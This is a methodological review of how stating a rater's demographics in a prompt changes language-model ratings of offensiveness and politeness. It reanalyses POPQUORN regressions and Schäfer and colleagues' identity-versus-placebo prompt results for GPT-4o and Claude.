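# How the annotation task changes the effect of demographic information on language model ratings

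## What does it mean for a rater's identity to affect a label?

Annotation means assigning a label or rating to a text, such as whether a review is positive or how offensive a comment is on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of language technology use these labels to train and test their systems. People used to do nearly all of this work, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do a growing share. A human rater's age, gender, race and education sometimes affect the rating. A language model has none of these traits, so researchers often write them into the prompt (the text the model receives) and ask for the rating that such a person would give. How much this changes the rating depends on the task. Comparing tasks requires care because "identity had an effect" can mean that human groups disagree, that the model's rating changed, or that it moved closer to the ratings of the people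 described in the prompt.

### Gold labels and perspectivism

One person's label is unreliable because people misread instructions, lose attention or click at random to finish sooner. Researchers therefore ask several people to label each text and merge the answers into a single "gold" label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual methods as majority vote for yes-or-no labels and averaging for rating scales. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces more elaborate methods back to one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates each rater's error rate together with the unknown true label.

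Suppose five raters score the offensiveness of the comment "Only an idiot would park there" as 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The most common score, 2, came from only two raters, and nobody gave the average, 2.8. If the comment has one true degree of offensiveness and the raters measure it imperfectly, either figure is a reasonable estimate. But perhaps the last two raters find "idiot" more insulting than the others do. In that case, the gold label represents an opinion that at most two of the five raters hold.

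Which of these readings is right depends on the question. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts a single gold label where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird, but rejects it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Fleisig and colleagues, however, cite image-labelling research in which raters differed even over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. A task is subjective if competent raters can disagree on it without any of them being wrong. Perspectivism is the position that differing labels on such tasks can be valid viewpoints, and that researchers should keep them instead of merging them. Plank calls the plausible differences "human label variation" and reserves "error" for things like slips of attention.

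One argument for perspectivism is that a majority vote always drops the less popular answer, so a view that a minority consistently holds disappears from the data. Fleisig and colleagues also distinguish statistical bias from prejudice. A rater far from the average is statistically biased, but may belong to the community a comment is about and understand the comment better than the other raters do, in which case the average rating reflects prejudice.

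Not every disagreement is informative. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four labelling tasks, so a single unusual rating may reflect the rater's view or a mistake. Task design also matters, since fine-grained scales produce more disagreement than yes-or-no labels. When raters do hold different views, demographics explain only part of the difference. In one hate speech study that Fleisig and colleagues discuss, race helped predict disagreement, but gender and education did not. Raters' social media use and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal.

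### Reading the statistics

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give the formula as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than random rating would give, and a negative value means that raters disagree systematically. A useful alpha requires more than one comment, because the chance level depends on how raters use the scale across a whole collection. Suppose the same five people also rate an openly abusive comment, in the same order, as 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5. A common measure of disagreement for rating scales is the squared difference between two ratings. Its average is 5.4 for pairs of ratings of the parking comment and 0.4 for pairs of ratings of the abusive one, and the mean of these is 2.9.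 For pairs picked from all ten ratings, regardless of comment, the average is 4.8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.9/4.8, or about 0.40.

Marzi and colleagues report the conventional thresholds for alpha: 0.80 is satisfactory, 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. Subjective tasks rarely reach these levels. In the seven datasets used in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), alpha ranged from 0.11 for a sentiment task to 0.59 for hate speech on Twitter. Perspectivists dispute whether such low agreement means the data are bad. Pei and Jurgens (2023), who introduced the POPQUORN dataset of ratings with rater backgrounds in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, point out that treating agreement as quality assumes that a true answer exists and that every disagreement is a mistake.

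Alpha also doesn't show who disagrees with whom, so researchers use mixed-effects regression for that. Suppose the first three raters are under 40 and the last two are over 60. On the parking comment, the older raters average 4.5 and the younger ones 1.67, a gap of 2.83 points. On the abusive comment, the gap is only 0.33. The regression estimates one typical gap while allowing each text its own baseline. Age is a "fixed effect" here, the variable under study. The text is a "random effect", one draw from the many texts the researcher might have picked. Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018), in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, use chicks from the same clutch to explain why this is needed. Measurements within one unit resemble each other, and an analysis that treats them as independent can find effects that are not there. The same problem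 applies to ratings of the same comment.

The result is a coefficient, which only has meaning relative to a reference group. In the example, the coefficient for over-60s is +1.58 when under-40s are the reference, so over-60s rate the same comment about a point and a half higher than under-40s. If over-60s are the reference instead, the same difference appears as a coefficient of −1.58 for under-40s.

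Marginal R-squared is the share of all the variation in ratings that the listed rater attributes explain. If one simply divides up the variation among the ten ratings, 28% goes with age, 46% with the difference between the two comments, and 26% with neither. That puts marginal R-squared at roughly 0.28. Conditional R-squared, which also credits the texts, is roughly 0.74. (A real mixed-effects model estimates these shares somewhat differently, and Harrison and colleagues want at least five groups, here texts, before trusting it.)

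Actual values are much smaller. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted such regressions to ten datasets of subjective labels and found marginal R-squared between 0.005 and 0.106. For comparison, they explained 0.719 of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012, but that model included attitudes and habits as well as demographics. Differences between texts also count toward the total variation, so a collection that mixes harmless comments with vile ones will show a lower marginal R-squared than a collection of borderline comments, even if the human groups differ by the same amount in both.

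### Demographic prompting

Demographic prompting means stating a rater's demographic attributes in the prompt and asking the model to rate as that person or group would. The two invented prompts below differ only in the rater's identity.

| Plain prompt | Demographic prompt |
|---|---|
| How offensive is this comment, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very)? Reply with a number. "Only an idiot would park there." | How offensive would a 62-year-old Black woman with a college degree find this comment, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very)? Reply with a number. "Only an idiot would park there." |

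A model's default rating is the one it gives to the plain prompt. Neither the plain prompt nor the demographic prompt has a standard wording. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviewed 47 earlier papers and found that demographic prompts differ mainly in the format that sets up the perspective and the descriptors that signal the demographics. For the format, Beck and colleagues ask how a person with certain attributes would rate the text, much as in the table, while Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, tell the model that it is that person. Schäfer and colleagues also use placebo prompts, which have the same form but state irrelevant facts such as a house number. They use two versions of "no identity", one that leaves demographics out and one that describes a person of any gender, race and age.

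Researchers also differ in what they treat as the model's answer. Some use the label it writes, while Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, use the probability it gives to each of the five options, which yields a distribution of ratings from one prompt.

### Group difference, shift and match

We can distinguish three quantities. Group difference is how much one human group's ratings differ from other groups' ratings of the same texts. Shift is how much the model's rating changes when we add an identity to the prompt, whether or not the change is correct. Match is how close the model's ratings are to the real ratings of the group or person named in the prompt. Beck and colleagues call shift "sensitivity" and match "performance".

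The next two examples are the parking comment again, with a larger invented panel, and an invented work email that people rate for politeness. The prompt names a woman in both cases, and group difference is the group's distance from the average of all raters.

| | Comment, offensiveness | Email, politeness |
|---|---|---|
| All human raters, average | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Women, average | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Model, default rating | 2.5 | 2.6 |
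| Model, asked to rate as a woman | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| **Group difference** | +0.1 | 0 |
| **Shift** | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| **Distance from women, before → after** | 0.3 → 1.4 | 0.8 → 0.1 |

When the prompt says the rater is a woman, the model's rating of the comment shifts by more than a full point and matches women's ratings much less closely. Women barely differ from other raters on the comment, and the model's default rating was already close to theirs. On the email, women don't differ from other raters, but the same prompt improves the match because the default rating was too low for everyone and the prompt happened to raise it.

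The arithmetic behind both columns is the same:

error after prompting = default error + shift − group difference,

where the default error is the model's default rating minus the average of all human raters. For the comment that is 0.4 + 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.4, and for the email −0.8 + 0.7 − 0 = −0.1. Group difference is a fact about people and would be the same if no model existed. Shift depends on the model and the prompt, and a researcher can measure it without a single human rating. Match depends on both of these and on the default error, which has nothing to do with identity. So a task can easily rank high on one quantity and low on another. A model could also ignore the prompt entirely on a task where human groups are far apart, which would give a large group difference and no shift.

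Averages hide some of this. Occhipinti and colleagues show a real Reddit comment, a sweary complaint about laws on what women may do with their bodies, that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. On a 1-to-5 scale the men gave two 2s and two 3s, and the women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the men cluster in the middle while the women split. To capture this, Occhipinti and colleagues score match on the whole spread of ratings:

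s = 1 − EMD ÷ 4.

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability you would have to move to turn the model's distribution of ratings into the group's, multiplied by the number of scale steps it moves. Its maximum on a five-point scale is 4, so s ranges from 0 (the two distributions are entirely at opposite ends) to 1 (they are identical). Δs is the change in s when the identity is added, and it measures the identity's effect on how closely the model's ratings match the group's.

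For this comment, the default rating of Llama 70B, an openly available model, averages about 3.5. When the model is asked to rate as a man, its average drops to about 2.5, and s against the men rises from 0.76 to 0.91. When it is asked to rate as a woman, its average drops to 1.2, with 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Whether this second change brings the model closer to the women depends on the measure. Its average is now further from theirs (1.3 points instead of 1.0), but s rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Eight raters and one comment are too few to support conclusions about men and women, but the example shows the risk of comparing "match" across studies that calculate it differently.

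Across 23 models, Occhipinti and colleagues found that stating an identity changed the ratings even where the human group did not differ from the rest. The more an identity raised the ratings, the worse they matched human ratings on offensiveness and the better they matched on politeness, where the models had started out too low. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested more directly whether group differences are linked to how well models match humans. For five models on five tasks, they ranked attributes such as age and race by their influence on human labels and by how well the model matched humans when the prompt stated that attribute. None of the 25 correlations between the two rankings was statistically significant, but some rankings contained only five attributes, so the test could have missed a moderate link.

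Hu and Collier did find that, on survey questions, the more respondents' attributes explained their answers, the better the models predicted those answers from the same attributes. The two results may be compatible. The attributes' influence ranged from weak to strong across the survey questions, but it was weak in most of the labelling datasets Hu and Collier examined, so stating a rater's identity could add little there.

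## How much do human ratings of offensiveness and politeness differ between groups?

Groups of raters differ a little when rating offensiveness and politeness, usually by less than a third of a point on a five-point scale. The main evidence is the POPQUORN dataset, because Pei and Jurgens recorded the same attributes for raters in both tasks. Ratings vary much more within groups than between them, which makes it hard to tell which group differences are real.

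### POPQUORN's two rating tasks

Pei and Jurgens recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the US population by sex, age and race. One panel rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and another rated workplace emails for politeness. Afterwards the raters reported their gender, race, age, education and occupation. The average ratings below come from *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which used the data to test language models.

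| | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,500 Reddit comments | 3,718 emails |
| Raters | 262 | 506 |
| Ratings | 13,036 | 25,042 |
| Ratings per text | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Imagined setting | You read the comment on Reddit | A colleague sent you the email |
| Scale | 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive) | 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite) |
| Average rating | 1.88 | 3.31 |
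| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The higher alpha for politeness doesn't show that people generally agree more about politeness, because alpha tends to be higher when the texts in a collection differ more from one another, and Pei and Jurgens chose the two sets differently. The comments come from Ruddit, an older collection that already had offensiveness scores. Pei and Jurgens took about half their sample from the mildly offensive range because they expected a rater's background to matter most in borderline cases. The emails include 1,372 originals from Enron, a US energy company, and 2,346 versions that participants had rewritten to sound more polite. The originals average 2.8 and the rewritten emails 3.6, so the email collection contains a contrast that the comments lack.

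The published counts also suggest that nobody rated both kinds of text, so differences between the tasks could be partly due to differences between the two sets of raters.

### Average gaps between groups

For each task, Pei and Jurgens fitted a mixed-effects regression with gender, race, age and education as fixed effects and the text as a random effect. The table gives the main coefficients, in points on the five-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the groups did not really differ.

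| Group | Reference group | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.02 | −0.04* |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.24* | −0.05 |
| Black | Asian | +0.18* | +0.19* |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.41* | +0.06 |
| White | Asian | −0.10* | +0.06* |
| Aged 25–29 | Aged 18–24 | −0.19* | +0.29* |
| Aged 45–49 | Aged 18–24 | −0.09* | +0.30* |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–24 | +0.31* | +0.25* |
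| Over 65 | Aged 18–24 | +0.12* | +0.21* |
| College degree | High school | −0.02 | −0.15* |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 | −0.14* |

Ratings differ by race in both tasks. Black raters rate the same comment 0.29 points more offensive than White raters do, and the same email 0.13 points more polite, based on the difference between the two groups' coefficients. Education matters only for politeness, where raters with a degree give slightly lower ratings. Men and women rate offensiveness almost identically, and their politeness ratings differ by a tiny but statistically significant amount.

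People over 60 gave higher offensiveness ratings than every younger age group. In the politeness task, the youngest raters found the emails less polite than all the older groups did.

Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be less used to the way people write on Reddit, and they link the education gap to social status, but they did not test either explanation. Another possibility is that some groups use the scale differently. Black raters and people over 60 rated comments as more offensive and emails as more polite, and a habit of choosing higher numbers would produce the same pattern. Testing this would require people who had rated both comments and emails.

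Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the original Ruddit scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and they conclude that Ruddit mostly reflects the views of White people. But the groups differ greatly in size. In Schäfer and colleagues' sample of the offensiveness ratings, three quarters came from White raters and 12% from Black raters. At 8.7 ratings per comment, the White average combines six or seven people's ratings, while the Black average is often a single rating and therefore much noisier. With an alpha of 0.29, the usual formula for the reliability of averages implies that this noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42. So the low correlation is roughly what one would expect if Black and White raters held the same views. The same problem affects Sun and colleagues' finding that scores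 from Black and Asian raters vary more than the overall scores.

### Fifty ratings from one person

A more serious weakness is that the regressions include a baseline for each text but not for each rater, although every rater contributed about 50 ratings. This makes the estimates look more certain than they are. For example, if one 62-year-old rates everything a point higher than most people do, the regression treats those 50 ratings as separate pieces of evidence that people in their early sixties see more offence, when they reflect one person's habit.

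The remedy is to add a second random effect, for the rater. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) did this in *Who and What?* when they reran the offensiveness regression. The gaps hardly changed, but their standard errors became about 3.6 times as large, and none of the gaps remained significant. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. The gap between Black and Asian raters, for example, stayed at 0.19 while its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16, so the data are compatible with any true gap from about −0.13 to +0.50.

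The growth in the standard errors also gives a rough idea of how much individuals differ. If each rater gives m ratings, and a share ρ of the variation left after accounting for texts and demographics comes from raters' personal leanings, then

growth in standard error = √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With m = 50 and a growth of 3.6, ρ is about 0.24. That corresponds to about 16% of all the variation in offensiveness ratings, several times what demographics explain. For estimating gaps between groups, the 13,036 ratings are therefore equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones.

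None of this shows that the groups agree. The choice of reference group matters too, because Asian raters made up only about 7% of the panel, or roughly 20 people, and any gap measured against so few people is uncertain. The comparison between Black and White raters is more precise. Going by the published standard errors and the approximate group sizes, the gap of 0.29 would have a standard error of about 0.11 even with the correction, so it would probably still be significant. (Someone should run that test instead of inferring the answer, and it is only one of many comparisons a researcher could pick.)

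Other gaps depend on very few people. The largest coefficient in the table, −0.41 for Hispanic raters on offensiveness, seems to come from about five people, and the one for non-binary raters from about seven. These headcounts are estimates based on the 95 and 124 ratings from those groups in Schäfer and colleagues' sample, which contains about 35% of the offensiveness data.

Maurer and colleagues did not rerun the politeness regression. If raters' personal leanings are equally strong in the politeness ratings, the regression's standard errors should also grow by a factor of about 3.6. The gap between college and high school graduates and the larger age gaps would then remain significant, but the race gaps and the small gap between men and women would not.

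Smaller samples from POPQUORN can mislead even more. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) sampled 1,000 ratings from each task. Men in their offensiveness sample gave an average rating of 1.77 and women 1.58. This gap was statistically significant and about nine times as large as the gap in the full data, but their test treats all ratings as independent and ignores which comments each person happened to see. In both tasks, they found the largest differences between age groups, which fits the full data better.

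### Gaps on particular texts

A regression coefficient averages over all texts, so it can hide gaps between groups that appear only on some of them. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a comment calling women's studies dumb, which raters in their twenties or younger gave a 5 and most raters aged 50 and above gave a 1. A joke about autism also received 5s from raters aged 18 to 24 and mostly 1s from those over 45. On average, however, raters over 60 find the texts more offensive than younger raters do.

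A finding by Maurer and colleagues may help explain this. In a larger analysis of the offensiveness ratings, they added measures of each comment's wording, such as how many of its words appear in lexicons of hateful or abusive language. Hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. If older raters react mainly to explicit words, they could find Reddit more offensive overall and still see nothing wrong with a remark that contains no slur. Two examples are too few to establish this, though.

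Differences between groups can also cancel out across comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, describe two comments on which men and women clearly disagree, but in opposite directions, so the difference disappears when the comments are pooled. They therefore check each comment separately for two peaks in its ratings, one low and one high. If men's ratings and women's ratings each form a single peak, gender accounts for the split. They then test whether gender explains the split better than random groups of the same size would.

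They applied this method to four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies. Gender and race helped explain split ratings in all four, and disagreement was greater between groups that were further apart, such as very religious and non-religious raters. So men and women in POPQUORN may still disagree on some comments, even though their average ratings don't differ. Maurer and colleagues found such a disagreement in another toxicity dataset, where women gave higher ratings than men to texts with slurs related to prostitution.

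POPQUORN has too few raters per comment to settle how much groups differ on individual comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that a reliable analysis needs up to 20 raters per comment, more than twice as many as POPQUORN has for either task. In the two datasets with five or six raters per comment, they also found splits in the ratings that would remain however the raters were grouped.

Some findings are unstable even with many raters. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the 4,309 raters of one toxicity dataset into two halves with similar demographics, who had rated the same texts. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. The effects also varied considerably across their four datasets of harmful language. Neither of these 2026 studies includes politeness, so directly comparing how much human groups differ in rating offensiveness and politeness still depends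 on POPQUORN's two panels.

### Explained variation in ten datasets

For a broader comparison, the table gives the marginal R-squared for each of Hu and Collier's ten datasets as a percentage. The last column sets aside differences between texts by dividing each percentage by the share of variation that does not come from the texts.

| Task and number of texts | Raters per text | Rater attributes recorded | Share of all variation explained | Share explained, leaving out differences between texts |
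|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (106,035) | 5.1 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| Social acceptability (9,740) | 6.1 | Demographics | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Irony (2,994) | 4.7 | Demographics | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Toxicity (626) | 5.5 | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Sentiment (14,071) | 4.2 | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Social bias (35,504) | 3.2 | Demographics | 3.1% | 11.4% |
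| **Offensiveness, POPQUORN (1,500)** | 8.7 | Demographics | **2.9%** | **4.1%** |
| Toxicity (299) | 29.6 | Demographics | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| **Politeness, POPQUORN (3,718)** | 6.7 | Demographics | **1.4%** | **2.5%** |
| Social acceptability (291) | 50.2 | Demographics | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| *US presidential vote, 2012* | *one question* | *Demographics, attitudes, behaviour* | *71.9%* | *71.9%* |

(Hu and Collier's text gives the range as 1.4% to 10.6%, but their table includes the 0.5%.)

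Rater attributes explain very little of the variation in offensiveness or politeness ratings, though about twice as much for offensiveness. Social bias ranks in the middle of the table, but near the top when differences between texts are left out, because the texts in its dataset differ so much.

The table isn't a reliable ranking of tasks, because datasets for the same task can evidently differ more than offensiveness and politeness do. Social acceptability appears both near the top and at the bottom, and the three toxicity datasets range from 1.7% to 10.6%.

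One reason is that researchers recorded different things about their raters. The toxicity dataset at the top includes whether raters consider toxic comments a problem, which is close to asking how they will rate them. The irony raters came from five countries, and when Hu and Collier removed one attribute at a time, using a sample of 600 items, country of residence made the largest difference for irony. This effect can't be measured in POPQUORN because all its raters live in the United States. When they did the same for politeness, age mattered most by far (1.9 percentage points, against 0.4 for race and 0.1 for gender). Other tasks are hard to compare for the same reason. Kamruzzaman and colleagues use five attributes for politeness and nine for sentiment, and their emotion dataset includes the occupations of the rater's parents. Another emotion dataset, in a survey by Xu and Jurgens, records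 personality and current mood.

Chance also inflates the figures, especially when there are few raters, because when many attributes are considered, one is likely to coincide with who rates harshly. This may be why the share of variance explained by rater attributes roughly doubled for two datasets when Hu and Collier analysed samples of 600 items, from 10.6% to 20% for toxicity and from 1.4% to 3% for politeness. For irony it stayed at 9%.

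A rough calculation shows how much this could matter in the full POPQUORN data. Pei and Jurgens's regression for offensiveness has 16 coefficients for the roughly 246 raters left after dropping people in very rare categories. Sixteen meaningless attributes would explain about 16/245, or 6.5%, of the differences between raters by chance. Personal leanings make up about 16% of all variation, so chance would contribute about 1 percentage point of the 2.9%. Politeness had about twice as many raters, and if their leanings were equally strong, chance would contribute about 0.4 points of the 1.4%. Subtracting these amounts leaves roughly 1.8% for offensiveness and 1.0% for politeness.

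## Does a stated identity move a model more on politeness than on offensiveness?

In the one study that set out to compare the two tasks, Schäfer and colleagues used the POPQUORN data and found that stating a rater's identity changed two models' politeness ratings slightly more than their offensiveness ratings. The difference was 0.05 to 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Among human raters, personal attributes explain slightly more of the variation in offensiveness ratings than in politeness ratings, so one would expect the opposite order, if any. However, irrelevant facts such as a house number moved the models' ratings about as much as identities did, so the shifts are partly due to something other than identity.

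### Prompts and measure

Schäfer and colleagues randomly drew three human ratings for each text, excluding raters who had withheld their demographic details. This gave them 4,500 ratings of 1,500 comments and 11,151 ratings of 3,717 emails. For each rating, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same text and the rater's gender, race, age, occupation and education, and had each model rate the text as that person. Newer models have since replaced both.

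They used three types of prompt, each in two wordings:

| Prompt type | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | "You are a person of gender [gender], race [race], age [age]", then occupation and education | The same, but beginning "Imagine you are" |
| Placebo | "You are a person of height [height], Zodiac sign [zodiac sign]", then a house number, something the person enjoys and a favourite colour | The same, but beginning "Imagine you are" |
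| No identity | "You are a person of any gender, any race, any age", then any occupation and any education | No description of a person |

In every prompt, the model is then asked to rate how offensive or polite the text is by answering with only one of five labels. The offensiveness labels are "not offensive", "slightly offensive", "moderately offensive", "very offensive" and "extremely offensive", scored 1 to 5. The politeness labels follow the same pattern. The placebo details are drawn at random from short lists, such as eight heights between 140 and 210 cm, or food, sleep and friends as things to enjoy.

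The measure of shift is the average absolute change in rating:

shift = average of |rating with the description − rating without an identity|.

Suppose a model gives an email a 3 by default, a 4 when rating as a 25-year-old and a 2 when rating as a 70-year-old. The changes are +1 and −1, so they average 0, but their absolute values average 1. If no rating moves by more than one step, a shift of 0.25 means one rating in four changed. The published shifts are averages over the two wordings, which gave similar results.

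### Shifts by task and by group

| | Offensiveness | Politeness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.25 | +0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.21 | +0.05 |

For both models, the politeness shift is about 30% larger than the offensiveness shift. The absolute gap is tiny, and Schäfer and colleagues question whether effects of this size matter in practice.

It is probably not an accident of which texts they used, though. If ratings move by one step or not at all, and the three ratings of each text count as only one piece of evidence, the gap has a standard error of about 0.012. Both gaps are around four times that. The order also holds for most kinds of people. Among the 25 groups with at least 100 ratings in each task, 22 have a larger shift on politeness for GPT-4o, and 22 do for Claude. (These are not 25 separate tests, because each rating counts once under gender, once under race,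 and so on.)

Schäfer and colleagues report that GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings shifted by 0.29 when the prompt described a non-binary person, compared with 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women. They take this to mean that GPT-4o's default ratings are closer to those it gives as a man or a woman. The pattern disappears for politeness, where the shifts were 0.24 for non-binary people, 0.26 for men and 0.24 for women. The offensiveness figure for non-binary people also rests on only 124 ratings.

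Claude's politeness shift also grows with age, from 0.16 for people aged 18 to 24 to 0.26 for those over 65. GPT-4o shows no such trend, and neither does Claude on offensiveness.

Claude's age pattern accounts for nearly all of its gap between the tasks. Averaging the published age groups, weighted by their number of ratings, gives the following shifts:

| | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
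| GPT-4o, rating as people under 40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, rating as people aged 40 and over | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Claude, rating as people under 40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Claude, rating as people aged 40 and over | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The gap between the two tasks is similar for both models, but GPT-4o shifts more on politeness for people of all ages, while Claude does so only for older people. The politeness sample contains more people aged 40 and over (63%, against 55% for offensiveness), but this has little effect, since Claude's politeness shift would still be about 0.20 with the same age mix in both tasks.

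But age may not be the cause. Claude's politeness shift is also larger for retired people (0.25) than for students (0.16), and for people with a graduate degree (0.25) than for those with only a high school diploma (0.17). Every demographic prompt states all five attributes, so the average for older people also reflects their occupation and education. Separating these effects would require prompts that state one attribute at a time, or a regression on all five.

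When Claude rated emails as an older person, its politeness ratings moved further from the default. Schäfer and colleagues describe this as greater sensitivity to politeness, but their figures don't show whether Claude rated the emails as ruder, more polite, or some of each.

### Placebo prompts

The idea for the placebo prompts comes from *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024), which compares demographic prompting to a drug trial. Patients may improve after taking any pill, so a trial gives some of them a pill without the drug. Similarly, a model may change its answer because the prompt contains extra words, whatever they are.

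Mukherjee and colleagues tested four models with cultural cues, such as a country or a typical food, and with irrelevant ones, such as a favourite planet or a house number. Some questions were on topics that depend on culture, such as etiquette, and others were on topics that don't, such as science. If a model uses cultural information sensibly, its answers should vary most when cultural cues accompany cultural questions. Only GPT-4 followed this pattern. Answers from Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied as much with irrelevant cues as with cultural ones.

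In an appendix, Schäfer and colleagues list the average shift for each placebo detail, such as each zodiac sign, but give no overall figure. The placebo column below averages their entries, weighted by the number of ratings. This average and the subtractions are this report's own calculations from the published tables.

| | Identity shift | Placebo shift | Identity minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
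| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.16 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.21 | 0.19 | +0.02 |
| **Politeness minus offensiveness, GPT-4o** | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| **Politeness minus offensiveness, Claude** | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

Stated identities moved ratings by less than irrelevant placebo details did in three of the four cases, and by only 0.02 points more in the fourth. A stated identity changed up to a quarter of GPT-4o's politeness ratings, but a height and a zodiac sign changed just as many.

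This does not prove that identity has no effect of its own, because absolute changes aren't additive. Suppose the extra words alone would raise a rating by one step and the identity would lower it by one. The measured shift would be 0, even though the identity had an effect. Subtracting the placebo shift therefore can't isolate the identity's contribution.

The comparison between tasks gives more support for an effect of identity. With placebos, the gap between the tasks is small for GPT-4o and slightly negative for Claude. With identities, the gap is larger by 0.04 points for GPT-4o and 0.07 for Claude. A general instability of politeness ratings does not explain this difference, because it should produce the same gap with placebos as with identities. On the same cautious assumptions as before, the differences are about two standard errors for GPT-4o and four for Claude, so the evidence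 is fairly weak for GPT-4o and stronger for Claude.

Most of the remaining difference between the two tasks comes from offensiveness, where identities moved ratings less than placebos did. Identities and placebos moved politeness ratings by nearly the same amount. An unusually weak effect on offensiveness ratings therefore describes the result at least as well as an unusually strong effect on politeness ratings.

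The baseline may partly explain why stated identities seem to have little effect. One of the two no-identity prompts mentions gender, race, age, occupation and education, so its wording is closer to the demographic prompt than to the placebo prompt. If models respond to wording, this would make identity shifts smaller than placebo shifts. But the baseline had the same form in both tasks, so it doesn't readily explain why identities shifted ratings clearly less than placebos only on offensiveness.

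The placebos may also imply something about the person. A height of 140 cm could suggest a child, and a zodiac sign could suggest someone who believes in astrology. If these associations affect a model's ratings, the placebo shift is too high a baseline for judging the effect of identity. Claude's offensiveness ratings shift slightly more for heights of 190 cm and above (0.22 to 0.24) than for shorter heights (0.19 or 0.20), but there is no obvious reason for this, and the difference could be chance.

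### The case that identity effects are more systematic

In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, Schäfer and colleagues concluded that identities changed the models' behaviour in a "more pronounced" way than placebos. In the version published in 2025, they changed this to "more systematic" and acknowledged that placebo shifts are substantial and sometimes exceed identity shifts, especially on offensiveness. They argue that absolute changes also include fluctuations with no consistent direction, and that the placebo shifts are about the same whichever height or colour the prompt states.

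The direction of rating changes matters as well as their size. Suppose a model rates 100 emails as a retired woman, and 25 ratings rise one step from its baseline. If it instead rates them as someone who lives at number 12, its ratings rise one step for 13 emails and fall one step for another 13. The house number, which is a placebo, produces the larger average absolute shift (0.26 against 0.25), but it leaves the average rating unchanged, while the identity raises it by 0.25 points. A researcher studying how retired women rate emails would care about the identity's effect and could treat the changes from the house number as noise.

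If the models behaved like this, identities would have a real effect that doesn't appear in the absolute figures. But Schäfer and colleagues don't report the average signed change, so we can't confirm this from their tables. Anyone could calculate the signed changes from the code and model answers they share on a web page, *LLMs' Default Demographics*.

The published tables allow a weaker test. If the models respond to who the person is, the shift should vary more across identities than across placebo details. The table gives the smallest and largest shifts, counting only groups with at least 100 ratings.

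| | Across identities | Across placebo details |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.21 |

Only Claude's politeness ratings clearly vary more between stated identities than between placebo details. Their shift rises fairly steadily with age, and each age group contains over 800 ratings, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's offensiveness ratings vary more between placebo details than between identities, and GPT-4o's politeness ratings vary about equally across identities and across placebo details.

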